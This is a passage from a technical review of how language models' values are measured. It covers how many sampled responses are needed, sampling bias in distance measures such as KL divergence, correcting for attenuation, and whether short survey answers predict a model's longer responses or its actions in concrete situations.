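| Responses | Margin around the 60% | Chance that the majority agrees | Chance that a 10% option never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none available | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | ±0.43 | 68% | 59% |
| 11 | ±0.29 | 75% | 31% |
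| 25 | ±0.19 | 85% | 7% |
| 101 | ±0.10 | 98% | below 0.01% |

The margins for five and 11 responses are rough, and the formula fails when all the responses agree, because it gives a margin of zero. Five identical answers are weak evidence of a firm position, since a model that gives some other answer 45% of the time will still give its main answer all five times in 5% of batches. For 100 identical answers to be equally likely, the model would have to give some other answer only 3% of the time.

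A low temperature makes rare answers even easier to miss. Shen and colleagues note that five samples at a temperature of 0.7 will miss a 10% option 81% of the time. If there are only two options, that figure is correct, because the lower temperature cuts the option's probability from 10% to about 4%. A 95% chance of seeing the option at least once then requires 29 responses at temperature 1 and 71 at 0.7. Adding nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes the option altogether, so it won't appear in any number of responses.

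Large models also vary between runs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji that goes with a tweet. They ran every query five times at a temperature of only 0.2, and over half of the queries produced inconsistent answers, although both models were highly consistent on mathematics. They measured consistency as the share of the five runs that gave the most frequent answer. With so few runs, this measure makes models look more consistent than they are. A model equally likely to give either of two answers would score 69% on average rather than 50%, partly because five responses can't divide evenly.

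Comparing two models takes more responses than describing one. If one model agrees with a statement 60% of the time and another 50%, a researcher needs about 385 responses from each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, to check whether an evaluation can test the hypothesis.

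### When one response per question is enough

Random errors partly cancel in an average over many questions. Suppose a questionnaire has 143 items, like Libovický's, and a model agrees with each of them with probability 0.6. If the researcher draws one independent response per item, the overall share of agreement has a margin of error of about ±0.08. A second run would give nearly the same share, but about 69 of the 143 answers would differ. The researcher could therefore report the overall share but not the model's position on any particular item.

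Miller gives a formula for deciding when extra responses are worth their cost. If each of *n* questions gets *K* responses, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

where Var(*x*) is the variation in expected scores between questions and *E*[σ²] is the average variation between responses to the same question. Only the second part shrinks as *K* grows. In Miller's example, a test scored right or wrong on which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two responses per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds.

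This formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a researcher who cares only about one specific set of questions can ignore the variation between them. Both cases occur in value surveys. When a researcher measures the distance between a model and the American public on 143 fixed items, the only uncertainty comes from variation between responses. A claim that the model is "traditional" in general also depends on which items the survey included, and sampling more responses can't reduce that uncertainty.

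Some studies use the same arithmetic to choose the number of questions. *Knowing But Not Doing*, a 2026 study of ten values, offers four choices per question, each representing a different value, so each value is available in 40% of the questions. To estimate how often a model chooses a value to within ±0.15, the study needed 107 questions. Halving that margin would have taken about 427. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent.

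Answers from the same conversation usually aren't independent, because the model's earlier answers are in its context when it gives the next one. The other items in a prompt can also affect a rating. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated items in sets of ten on a scale from −10 to 10, and the same item's rating varied across sets with a standard deviation of 2.49 on one list of items and 2.38 on another. Averaging over many different sets still gave reliable ratings.

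Even weak dependence between answers can remove most of the benefit of a long questionnaire. If the 143 answers in one conversation have an average correlation of 0.05, the variance of their mean is 1 + 142 × 0.05 = 8.1 times what it would be if they were independent, so they carry about as much information as 18 independent answers. Miller found a similar problem in ability tests with several questions about the same text. On one reading test, the standard error was three times as large after he accounted for the grouping. The remedy is to treat each conversation as one unit and run several, since a single conversation gives no measure of how much the result varies between conversations.

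Spreading a fixed number of responses over many wordings can make the estimate much more precise. Suppose the probability of agreeing averages 0.6 but varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.1. Drawing 100 responses to each of three wordings gives a margin of error of about ±0.13 for the overall average, while drawing one response to each of 300 wordings gives about ±0.06. But the researcher needs at least two responses to some wordings to tell how much of the variation comes from the wording and how much from random sampling.

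### Distances from a population

Distance measures are harder to estimate because sampling error pushes them in one direction. An average can come out too high on one question and too low on another, but a squared gap can't be negative. If a researcher averages *n* independent responses to a question and then squares the gap from the human mean *h*, the expected result is

$$E[(\bar X_n - h)^2] = (\mu - h)^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{n}$$

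where *μ* is the model's true average. For an exact copy of the American answers to the item about work and spare time, the expected gap would be 0.073 with one response and 0.007 with ten, instead of zero. For comparison, the mean squared difference between the American and British populations is 0.009. Averaging over more questions doesn't help, because the extra amount is positive on every question where the model's answers vary.

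KL divergence has a larger bias of the same kind. Let *q* be the model's true distribution over the options, *q̂* the shares in the sample, and *p* the human distribution. The measured divergence is

$$D(\hat q\,\|\,p) = -H(\hat q) - \sum_o \hat q(o)\ln p(o)$$

where *H* is the entropy, which grows as the answers spread out over the options. The sum on the right has no bias, because the sample shares are correct on average. The entropy does have one. A small sample misses some of the rarer options, so the model's answers look more concentrated than they are. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, derive the approximate size of this error, (*k* − 1)/(2*n*) for *k* options and *n* samples. The measured KL divergence is too high by the same amount:

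$$E[D(\hat q\,\|\,p)] \approx D(q\,\|\,p) + \frac{k-1}{2n}$$

The next table shows how much each measure would rise from sampling alone. The figures are calculated from the two formulas, not measured on a model.

| Responses | Increase in squared gap (variance 0.073) | Increase in KL, four options | Increase in KL, ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0073 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.0024 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
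| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

In Libovický's comparison of six countries, KL divergences ranged from 0.07 between the United States and the United Kingdom to 0.44 between Germany and Iran. On a ten-point scale, sampling only ten responses could therefore make a model that matched the American public exactly appear to differ from it as much as Germany differs from Iran. The distances between countries have almost none of this bias because the survey had at least 1,200 respondents in each country.

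The KL formula is rough when *n* is small. For ten options and ten responses, it gives a bias of 0.45, but an exact calculation gives 0.53 if the model spreads its answers evenly over the options. If the model puts 90% on one option and divides the rest evenly, the exact bias is 0.23, which is still more than three times the smallest distance between two countries. The bias is zero if the model always gives the same answer.

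Researchers can subtract the expected bias, a method known as the Miller–Madow correction. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) applies it to the entropy of five responses, using the number of different answers that appeared. This limits the correction to 0.4, whereas the formula would give 0.9 for a ten-point scale if the model can use every option. The correction is also least dependable for small samples, where the bias is largest. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) guarantees its accuracy only for samples at least 15 times as large as the number of options, or 150 responses on a ten-point scale.

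More elaborate estimators do better on small samples. When Arora and colleagues repeated a linguistic study with one of these estimators, the measured effect fell by nearly half in every language but remained significant in most. Their data had far more categories than a survey question has, so a survey researcher may find it easier to draw more responses.

The result also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The formula above compares the model's sampled answers with the human distribution. If the researcher reverses the two, any option that some people chose but the model's sample missed makes the result infinite. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) shows that this simple estimate has an infinite bias and proposes an adjusted version. Even with large samples, the two directions give different values, such as 0.07 and 0.15 between the United States and the United Kingdom.

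### Libovický's sample-size curves

Libovický also used LLaMA 3's answers and the American survey data to measure how the two distances stabilize as the number of sampled conversations grows. The mean squared difference came within 0.005 of its final value after about 100 samples, while KL divergence took several hundred to stabilize fully.

The bias in the squared gap explains only part of this. With a variance of 0.073, the bias would already be below 0.005 after 15 samples. The rest is probably random variation, which averages out slowly when all the answers in a conversation depend on one another.

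Estimates stabilized with fewer responses when prompts asked for reasoning than when they asked for a direct answer. Libovický suggests that reasoning gives the answers more structure and so reduces their variance. The total number of tokens may not fall, however, because each answer with reasoning uses far more of them.

The paper recommends "dozens of samples" in the abstract and "at least 100" in the conclusion. Its curves support the larger number for the mean squared difference and an even larger one for KL divergence. A tolerance of 0.005 is loose, since it is more than half the distance between the American and British populations. The curves come from one small model, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. At temperature 1, the answers would usually vary more, so the same precision would take more samples.

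Few earlier studies drew that many. Of the 15 in Libovický's table that sampled responses, ten drew no more than ten per question, one drew 30 and four drew 100. Some of their conclusions may still hold, since an average over many questions can be accurate with few responses to each, but the distances some of them reported are less certain.

### Correlations between answers

Repeated sampling can also show whether a model's answers to different questions correlate in the way people's do. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the population agrees with each of two statements. In the first country, the same people agree with both, while in the second, agreeing with one is independent of agreeing with the other. Mean squared difference and KL divergence compare answers to each question separately, so both would be zero between these two countries.

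Libovický introduced self-correlation distance to detect such differences. It compares the correlations between every pair of questions in human and model answers. For humans, the correlation is across respondents. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. For a model, the correlation is across sampled conversations, so the measure can't be used with greedy decoding. The distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two correlation tables, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

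Libovický reports self-correlation distances of 1.1 to 2.1 between models and human populations, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between the populations of different countries. Mistral with reasoning prompts was the closest to Americans on the other two measures, but its self-correlation distance from them was 1.62. Its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's answers are. Libovický concludes that the models reproduce typical opinions in an overly rigid pattern, so a close match on average answers can overstate how similar a model is to a population.

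The gap between models and people is less clear than those ranges suggest, because the paper's full results include several model distances below 1.1. For example, LLaMA 3's direct answers in English were 0.93 from the Chinese answers and 0.95 from the German ones, which is within the range between human populations. A good score on one measure also does not reliably go with a bad score on the other. The correlation between self-correlation distance and mean squared difference was −0.39 across all setups, but positive for EuroLLM and Qwen.

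Sampling error also inflates this measure. A correlation estimated from 100 conversations has a typical error of about 0.10 when the true value is near zero, compared with 0.02 for the 2,596 American respondents. These errors add up over thousands of pairs of questions, so 100 conversations would show some distance from the American public even if the model copied it perfectly. A fairer baseline would compare random groups of people the same size as the model's sample.

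The format of the test may produce some of the rigidity too. A model might repeat a number because it gave that number earlier in the conversation, which would create correlations between unrelated questions. Randomizing the question order each time would help separate this effect from a real connection between opinions.

### Reading the whole distribution

For one-token answers, a researcher can avoid sampling error by reading the probabilities of all the options. Miller recommends this whenever the probabilities are available and the model doesn't write out its reasoning first. In his example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, reading the probabilities lowers the variance of the average score by two-thirds compared with sampling one answer per question. An unlimited number of samples would lower it by the same amount.

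Zhang and colleagues based the largest study of this kind on option probabilities. They put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models, 83 of them open-weight and 23 closed. Each question appeared in 625 contexts, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and social hierarchy. That makes about 150,000 queries per model. For each context, they turned the answers into scores on the ten values in Schwartz's theory. The contribution of a question *q* to a value is

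$$w_q \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,\phi(a)$$

where *P*(*a* | *q*) is the probability of answer *a*, *φ*(*a*) is the score for that answer, and *w*<sub>q</sub> is 1, −1 or 0 depending on whether the question supports the value, opposes it or has nothing to do with it. On the importance of friends, for example, "very important" scores 1.00 and the other answers score 0.66, 0.33 and 0. A model that gives these options probabilities of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% gets a score of 0.87. Greedy decoding would give it 1.00.

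They conclude that language models' values are concentrated and lie outside the range of human populations. Most models were farther from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in average position and the rest from spread.

The method has no sampling error when the probabilities come directly from the model, but the formula averages over the options and so discards the spread within each context. A model that splits its answers evenly between the two ends of a scale gets the same score as one that always picks the middle. Only the variation between contexts remains. A model whose probabilities matched a country's answers exactly in all 625 contexts would therefore show no spread, even though the people in that country differ from one another. This weakens the finding that 11 of 21 representative models varied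 less than any national population. The problem doesn't affect the difference in average position.

The average position depends instead on how the researchers linked questions to values. Five language models labeled the questions by majority vote. All five linked the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, and the researchers treat such unanimity as a sign of high confidence. Benevolence, which they define as concern for the welfare of people close to oneself, seems at least as natural a choice, and estimating the probabilities more precisely can't correct a doubtful label like this.

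Zhang and colleagues asked every question independently to keep earlier answers from influencing later ones. As a result, the study can't measure self-correlation distance, which needs many answers from the same conversation. The probability of a label may also not reflect what the model would write in a full reply.

When a model reasons before answering, its option probabilities are again subject to sampling error, because they depend on the particular reasoning it generated. Researchers can then only estimate the distribution from repeated responses, with the margins and biases calculated above. The same is true for closed models whose providers don't disclose token probabilities.

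## Testing whether short answers predict long responses

Even exact option probabilities don't show whether the options a model selects predict what it writes at length. Researchers can test this by ranking a model's values from its short answers and again from its long responses, then correlating the two rankings. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2026) did this for base and aligned versions of five small models. The correlations were weak, but the long responses also agreed poorly with one another, so part of the mismatch may be noise.

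### Why a ranking may change with length

In one of the study's dilemmas, Emma has a terminal illness and is deciding whether to announce it on social media. The dataset links disclosure to honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and silence to self, privacy and independence. A model that answers "disclose" supports six values without showing which mattered most. A long response can open with the support friends might offer, put honesty second and give courage a single sentence. It can also recommend telling only close friends, which gives weight to privacy and matches neither option. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, likewise criticizes binary choices for compressing such conflicts, although it maps its own open-ended questions to a multiple-choice format to keep scoring consistent.

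Length also affects which values appear in a response. If each argument expresses up to five values, a response with five arguments can cover at most 25 values, while one with 20 arguments can cover up to 100. To give 20 arguments, a model may have to include some that it would leave out of a shorter response, such as arguments for the other side.

A long response also builds on its own earlier sentences. If it opens with an argument about honesty, it may go on to discuss trust and integrity, while an opening about the distress of Emma's friends may lead it to discuss compassion.

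Factual questions provide evidence of this kind of dependence. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 questions, asked both singly and in groups of five within one longer query. In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. After four correct answers in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with 24% after three errors in a row. Earlier answers may not have caused all of this difference, since four correct answers also suggest that the model knows the topic well. Almost all the models were more accurate when answering the questions separately, so the format can change an answer even when the question has a correct one.

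### Turning decisions into value scores

The short answers were responses to 1,360 everyday dilemmas that Chiu, Jiang and Choi generated with GPT-4 for *DailyDilemmas* (2024). Each dilemma offers two actions, and GPT-4 also listed the values behind each action, drawn from a final set of 301. The tested model saw the dilemma but not these lists, and had to reply with only "Action 1" or "Action 2".

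Chiu and colleagues counted how often a model chose or rejected each value, which gives equal credit to every value on the chosen side. Nair and Wang wanted to separate those values, so they used a rating system for team games. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes how to infer each player's skill from team results. In Nair and Wang's study, each value is a player, each action is a team, and the action the model chooses is the winning team.

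TrueSkill represents the strength of each value *v* as a normal distribution with mean *μ*<sub>v</sub> and standard deviation *σ*<sub>v</sub>, which start at 25 and 8.33. The strength of a team is the sum of its members' strengths. Leaving draws aside, the probability that action *A* beats action *B* is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sum_{v \in A}\mu_v - \sum_{v \in B}\mu_v}{\sqrt{\sum_{v \in A \cup B}(\sigma_v^2 + \beta^2)}}\right)$$

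where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *β* is a constant for random variation in performance. After each decision, the means rise for values on the chosen side and fall for those on the rejected side. Surprising results move them more. The final mean *μ*<sub>v</sub> is the short-answer score for that value.

Nair and Wang illustrate this with two decisions, processed in order:

| Chosen side | Rejected side | Change in each mean |
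|---|---|---|
| Honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion | Privacy, independence | 0.013 up or down |
| Honesty, courage, integrity | Compassion, empathy, sacrifice, consideration | About 4.45 up or down |

Honesty and courage, which were on the chosen side twice, end at 29.47. Compassion and empathy, which were on the chosen side once and the rejected side once, end at 20.56.

The second decision moved the scores more than 300 times as far as the first because of the number of values on each side. In the first decision, five values with a mean of 25 each added up to 125, and two added up to 50. With the system's standard settings, the five values had a 99.9% probability of winning, so their win barely changed the scores. In the second decision, three values beat four, a result with a probability of only about 16%. If the model had chosen privacy and independence in the first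 dilemma, their scores would each have risen by about 9.5 points.

A weakness of the method is that a model choosing actions at random would, at least at first, raise the scores of values that GPT-4 tended to put on the shorter list. Repeating the questions would not reveal this, because the lists stay the same. The order of the dilemmas can also matter, since TrueSkill updates its scores after each decision, so an evaluator should check whether shuffling them changes the ranking.

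Rare values have especially uncertain scores. Chiu and colleagues generated more than 50,000 dilemmas, removed values that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, and then sampled 1,360 dilemmas. A value that barely met the minimum would appear in about three of the sampled dilemmas. Its score would depend heavily on the values listed beside it, but would count as much as the score for honesty in a correlation across all 301 values.

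### Turning argument order into value scores

For the long responses, the prompt required exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments, in an order that reflected the model's "own value preferences". The model had to start with arguments for the action it agreed with. GPT-4o then separated the arguments and assigned each one values from the same list of 301.

The score depends on where a value first appears. If *R*<sub>v</sub> is the set of responses that mention value *v*, *f*<sub>r</sub>(*v*) is the number of the first argument in response *r* that expresses it, and *k* is the number of arguments, then

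$$w_v = -\frac{1}{|R_v|}\sum_{r \in R_v}\frac{f_r(v)}{k}$$

The minus sign gives values that appear earlier a higher score. This invented example uses three responses with ten arguments each:

| Value | First argument in response A | In response B | In response C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.30 |
| Privacy | 6 | 2 | Absent | −0.40 |
| Tradition | Absent | Absent | 1 | −0.10 |

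Tradition ranks highest, although two of the three responses never mention it, because the formula measures only how early a value appears in the responses that include it. TrueSkill instead measures how well a value explains the model's choices. In addition, GPT-4 assigned values to the actions, while GPT-4o assigned them to the arguments. Even a perfectly consistent model could therefore receive two different rankings.

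### The measured correlations

The published paper gives exact figures for some of the models, including two larger ones, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, which had only a limited test. The next table covers the dilemmas with ten arguments per response. "Base" models have only learned to predict text, while "aligned" models have also been trained to follow instructions and produce responses that people prefer. To get the correlation between long responses, Nair and Wang sampled ten responses to each question at temperature 0.9, calculated a value ranking from each sample, and averaged the correlations over all pairs of samples.

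| Model | Short and long, base | Short and long, aligned | Between long samples, base | Between long samples, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

In a separate test with three sets of example answers in the prompt, the aligned Gemma 2 9B had correlations of 0.22 to 0.24 between short and long responses and 0.49 to 0.52 between different long responses. The other two models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, had low consistency between short and long responses.

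With 301 values, a correlation must exceed about 0.11 to be statistically significant. Of the ten correlations for the small models, four were significant with 10 arguments and two were significant with 20. Even a significant correlation can have little predictive use. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.12 means the short answers put a random pair of values in the same order as the long responses 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Another set of long responses from the same model, which has a correlation of 0.36 with the first set, would do so 62% of the time.

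According to a footnote in the paper, the larger models had lower correlations, but its tables show the opposite for correlations between short and long responses. The aligned Qwen2 72B has the highest correlation in the table, 0.38. This suggests that results from models with seven to nine billion parameters may understate the consistency of larger ones, although two model families are not enough to establish a trend.

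Nair and Wang also compared the rankings from responses of different lengths. The rankings from 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other better than either did with the ranking from 5, particularly on the dilemmas. The abstract describes the correlations between lengths as about as weak as those between short and long responses. But the scale on the paper's chart of individual models reaches 0.8 for the dilemmas, while the scale on its chart of short against long responses reaches 0.2, so rankings from different lengths probably agree with each other considerably better than with the short answers.

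Nair and Wang's 2025 preprint also compared responses of different lengths on 63 OpinionQA questions, such as how important it is for gun owners without children at home to warn visitors with children about the guns. The short answers to these questions have no value labels, so they can't be used to test whether short answers predict long responses. The long responses were less consistent than those for the dilemmas, which Nair and Wang interpret as a sign that models' values are more stable in everyday situations than on social issues. However, a ranking from 63 questions would be noisier than one from hundreds of dilemmas even if the values were equally stable.

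Alignment raised the correlation between short and long responses for both sizes of Llama and Qwen in the table. It also made long responses more consistent with one another for all of these models except Qwen2 7B. Consistency between responses of different lengths improved on the dilemmas, but the effects on OpinionQA were mixed. Unlike the aligned models, the base models received three example answers in their prompts. Changing the examples barely affected the correlations, so the examples probably explain little of the difference between base and aligned models. The "before" version of OLMo had already received some instruction training.

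The paper's main example is a computer technician who finds illegal content on a client's machine. In its short answers, the aligned Llama 3 8B chose not to report the client. Its long responses often began with reasons to report, such as preventing harm to others, and mentioned the client's privacy later. Respect for privacy had the second-highest short-answer score of all the values, 40.32, but on average it first appeared 44% of the way through the long responses.

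Nair and Wang describe this as an inversion of the value order. But the prompt required the model to begin with arguments for the action it agreed with, so the model may have changed its decision. That would be a more serious inconsistency than making the same decision for different reasons. A correlation between value rankings can't distinguish the two, but an evaluator can by recording which action each long response supports.

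### How much of the mismatch could be noise

If a model's long responses produce a different value ranking every time, no short test can predict a single ranking well. Psychologists describe the repeatability of a score as its reliability, often estimated as the correlation between two repeated measurements. If the errors in two measures are independent, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{short}}\,R_{\text{long}}}$$

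where *R*<sub>short</sub> and *R*<sub>long</sub> are the reliabilities of the two measures. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the square root is 0.63, so even two measures of exactly the same ranking would show a correlation of only 0.63 on average. An observed correlation of 0.30 would correspond to a true one of 0.30 / 0.63, or about 0.47. Psychologists call this effect attenuation, and the division that reverses it is Spearman's correction.

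The published figures allow a rough correction for the aligned models, using the correlation between long samples as the reliability of the long ranking. Nair and Wang don't report the reliability of the short answers, so the table shows results under three assumptions about it.

| Aligned model | Observed | Corrected, short reliability 1.0 | Corrected, short reliability 0.8 | Corrected, short reliability 0.5 |
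|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

For Llama 3 8B, the correlation stays low under all three assumptions, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch. For Qwen2 72B, noise could account for much of it. Its short and long rankings may reflect similar preferences that a single set of long responses measures poorly.

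The correction also complicates the claim that alignment makes short and long responses more consistent. For Llama 3 70B, alignment raised the observed correlation from 0.26 to 0.30. But if the short answers were perfectly reliable, the corrected correlation would fall from 0.67 before alignment to 0.43 after it, because the base model's long responses were much less repeatable. Alignment may therefore have made the long rankings more stable without bringing them closer to the short ones.

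These corrected values have wide margins of error. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, examined the same problem in psychological tests of attention and self-control. In one of their examples, a true correlation of 0.78 appeared as 0.33 because of noise between trials. When they simulated typical studies with a true correlation of 0.80, Spearman's correction gave values from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% of them exceeded 1, the maximum possible correlation. The base Llama 3 70B's reliability of 0.15 is too low for a dependable correction.

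The formula also assumes independent errors. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that other kinds of error can raise or lower a correlation. For example, an unusual word in a dilemma might push both the short answer and the long response toward privacy. The two would then agree more than the model's general preferences would make them, and the correction would magnify the agreement. The reliabilities come from samples at temperature 0.9, so they may not apply to long responses generated with other settings.

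Evaluators should report both the corrected and uncorrected correlations because they have different uses. Predicting a single set of long responses requires the uncorrected figure, since those responses include the noise. The corrected figure estimates how closely the model's average tendencies match across formats. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats a warning that corrected correlations are unsuitable for significance tests and don't replace precise measurement.

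### Order as a measure of preference

The long-response score is valid only if a model puts its most important values first. Writers can also start with the most familiar argument or save the strongest for last. The prompt asks for an order of preference to prevent this, but a small model may not follow that instruction reliably. The study doesn't separately check whether the order reflects the weight a model gives each argument.

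The instruction also makes the responses less like those in ordinary use, because people rarely ask a chatbot for exactly ten arguments ranked by its own preferences. Someone in Emma's position would more likely ask what to do, and the model might recommend one action, discuss two or three considerations and ask a question in return. The correlations come from long, ordered lists of arguments, so they may not apply to advice.

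Nair and Wang also measured how varied the arguments for each value were by compressing them, since repetitive text compresses more. Values with higher short-answer scores tended to have more varied arguments. For the base Llama 3 8B, the correlation between short-answer scores and the compression ratio was −0.24 on a subset of 50 dilemmas, where a lower ratio means more varied text. The same model's short-answer scores had a correlation of −0.10 with argument order, the opposite of the direction expected if the model were consistent. The short answers may therefore contain some information about the long text that argument order does not capture.

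Arguments for preferred values also tended to be less specific, though this relationship was significant in only four of the ten small models. In some responses, an argument for a less favored value came with a counterargument, which made it longer and more detailed. A judge that treated detail as a sign of commitment could therefore rank less favored values above preferred ones.

GPT-4o's labels add further error. On 200 arguments from the aligned Llama 3 8B, 94% of the values GPT-4o assigned were relevant, but it found only about 73% of the relevant values in a pool suggested by GPT-5 and filtered by one of the researchers. When GPT-4o misses the first mention of a value, that value appears to come later than it did. If GPT-4o misses some values more often than others, the error will be similar in every sample, so the rankings from long responses could look reliable and still be wrong.

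### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated this comparison on models released in 2026. The closest test is in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which studied ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models rated 40 short portraits from a values questionnaire and also responded to situations in which two values conflict. GPT-4o scored those responses on the ten values in Schwartz's theory. Relative to the other values, benevolence and tradition scored higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while conformity and power scored lower for nine.

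On average across the values, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction, compared with about 6.2 expected if each model moved up or down at random. The change is therefore fairly consistent across models, but it may not be due to length, because the questionnaire presents one value at a time in the abstract, while the conflicts describe a situation and set two values against each other.

*Persona Perspectives* (2026) matches topics more closely by using the same controversial statements in both short and open formats, although it tests only a small older model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each statement, the model gave one yes-or-no answer and ten open responses of up to 800 tokens, which Gemma 4 31B rated as affirming, ambivalent or denying. With only one yes-or-no answer per statement, the study can't estimate how repeatable the short answers are. On moral questions, the two formats also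 measured somewhat different things. The short version asked whether an action was wrong, while the open version only told the model that the user wanted to do it, and Gemma counted practical help as endorsement.

### Running the check

To test whether a survey predicts a model's longer writing, an evaluator should start with a short and a long version of each question, both about the same situation. The short version has fixed options, and the same value labels should apply to the answers to both. For Emma's dilemma, the long version could ask what she should do. A second long version that asks for ordered arguments would show whether asking for them changes the result.

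Each version then needs repeated responses. The evaluator can use the Spearman–Brown formula, applied earlier to judges' average scores, to calculate how reliability grows as rankings from more long responses are averaged. The table starts from the 0.36 of the aligned Llama 3 8B and assumes a reliability of 0.8 for the short answers.

| Long responses per question | Reliability of the average ranking | Highest correlation to expect with the short answers |
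|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Averaging over ten responses raises the ceiling on the correlation by about half and makes Spearman's correction much smaller. Nair and Wang had already sampled ten long responses per question, so they could have compared the short answers with the average of those ten.

The evaluator can estimate the reliability of each format by splitting its repeated responses into two halves, calculating a ranking from each half and correlating the two rankings. This gives two short-answer rankings and two long-response rankings, so there are four correlations between the formats. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of gene activity in yeast, combines all four in its version of Spearman's correction. Suppose the two short-answer rankings have a correlation of 0.80, the two long-response rankings 0.70,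 and the correlations between formats average about 0.40. The ceiling is √(0.80 × 0.70), or 0.75, and the corrected correlation is 0.40 / 0.75, or 0.53.

The margin of error should come from repeating the whole calculation on random resamples of the questions. Treating the 301 values as independent would make the result look too precise, because related values such as honesty and integrity often appear in the same dilemmas.

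A final comparison is between one model's short answers and a different model's long responses. Most models probably rank respect above power, so one model's short answers may predict the long responses of any other model. If model A's short-answer ranking has a correlation of 0.40 with its own long responses and 0.38 with model B's, the survey has mostly measured what the two models have in common and is weak evidence about how model A's writing differs from that of other models.

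## Testing survey scores against responses to concrete situations

Survey questions usually name the value they measure, such as the importance of family. Users are more likely to describe a situation, such as a spouse who wants to move elderly parents into the home, and ask what to do. Researchers can test whether a model's survey score predicts its response to such a situation. Depending on the test, the model may rate an action, pick one from a list, or write a reply. Ratings and choices are categorical outputs, so tests that use them can't show whether a survey score predicts long responses.

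### Ratings and choices

The example of the elderly parents comes from Shen and colleagues, who also ran the robustness comparison of three scoring methods. For each question from the World Values Survey, GPT-4-turbo wrote ten situations, each with two actions that people with opposite values might take. In the elderly parents example, the main character either prepares a room for the in-laws or suggests an assisted living facility nearby. GPT-4 then filtered out situations that it rated as unrealistic or unrelated to the survey question. The tested models scored each action separately by how much they favored it. The researchers correlated these scores with the probability that the model had assigned to the matching end of the survey scale.

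Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. They reached about 0.4 for the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters when the survey answers came from generated replies. For some smaller models, the correlation was negative or not significant. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in the ratings, and one of 0.4 for 16%.

The design partly explains these low figures. Each survey question gives one score for all ten situations, so it can't predict how ratings differ between them. Suppose 25% of the variation in ratings comes from differences between survey questions and 75% from the details of each situation. Even a perfect survey score would then correlate at only √0.25, or 0.50, with individual ratings, but at 0.88 with the average rating over ten situations. An action can also fit more than one value. For example, someone might suggest assisted living because they care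 about the parents.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values models stated with the actions they chose. Models first rated their agreement with each of 56 values in 132 combinations of country and topic, such as health in Nigeria. They then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that opposed it. An action expressing social power, for example, might be deciding which doctor the whole family visits. The paper measured how well the ratings matched the choices with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of actual cases that are predicted. The score ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's score varied by country, from 0.67 for the United States to 0.47 for the Philippines.

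GPT-4o-mini's choice contradicted its stated view in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, so the two matched 84.5% of the time. The F1 score is lower, at 0.56, probably because it counts only matches on "disagree", the rarer answer. If so, the published figures imply that about 71% of cases would match by chance, because the model agreed with most values in both tasks. Its stated views predicted its choices better than chance, but less well than the 84.5% match rate suggests.

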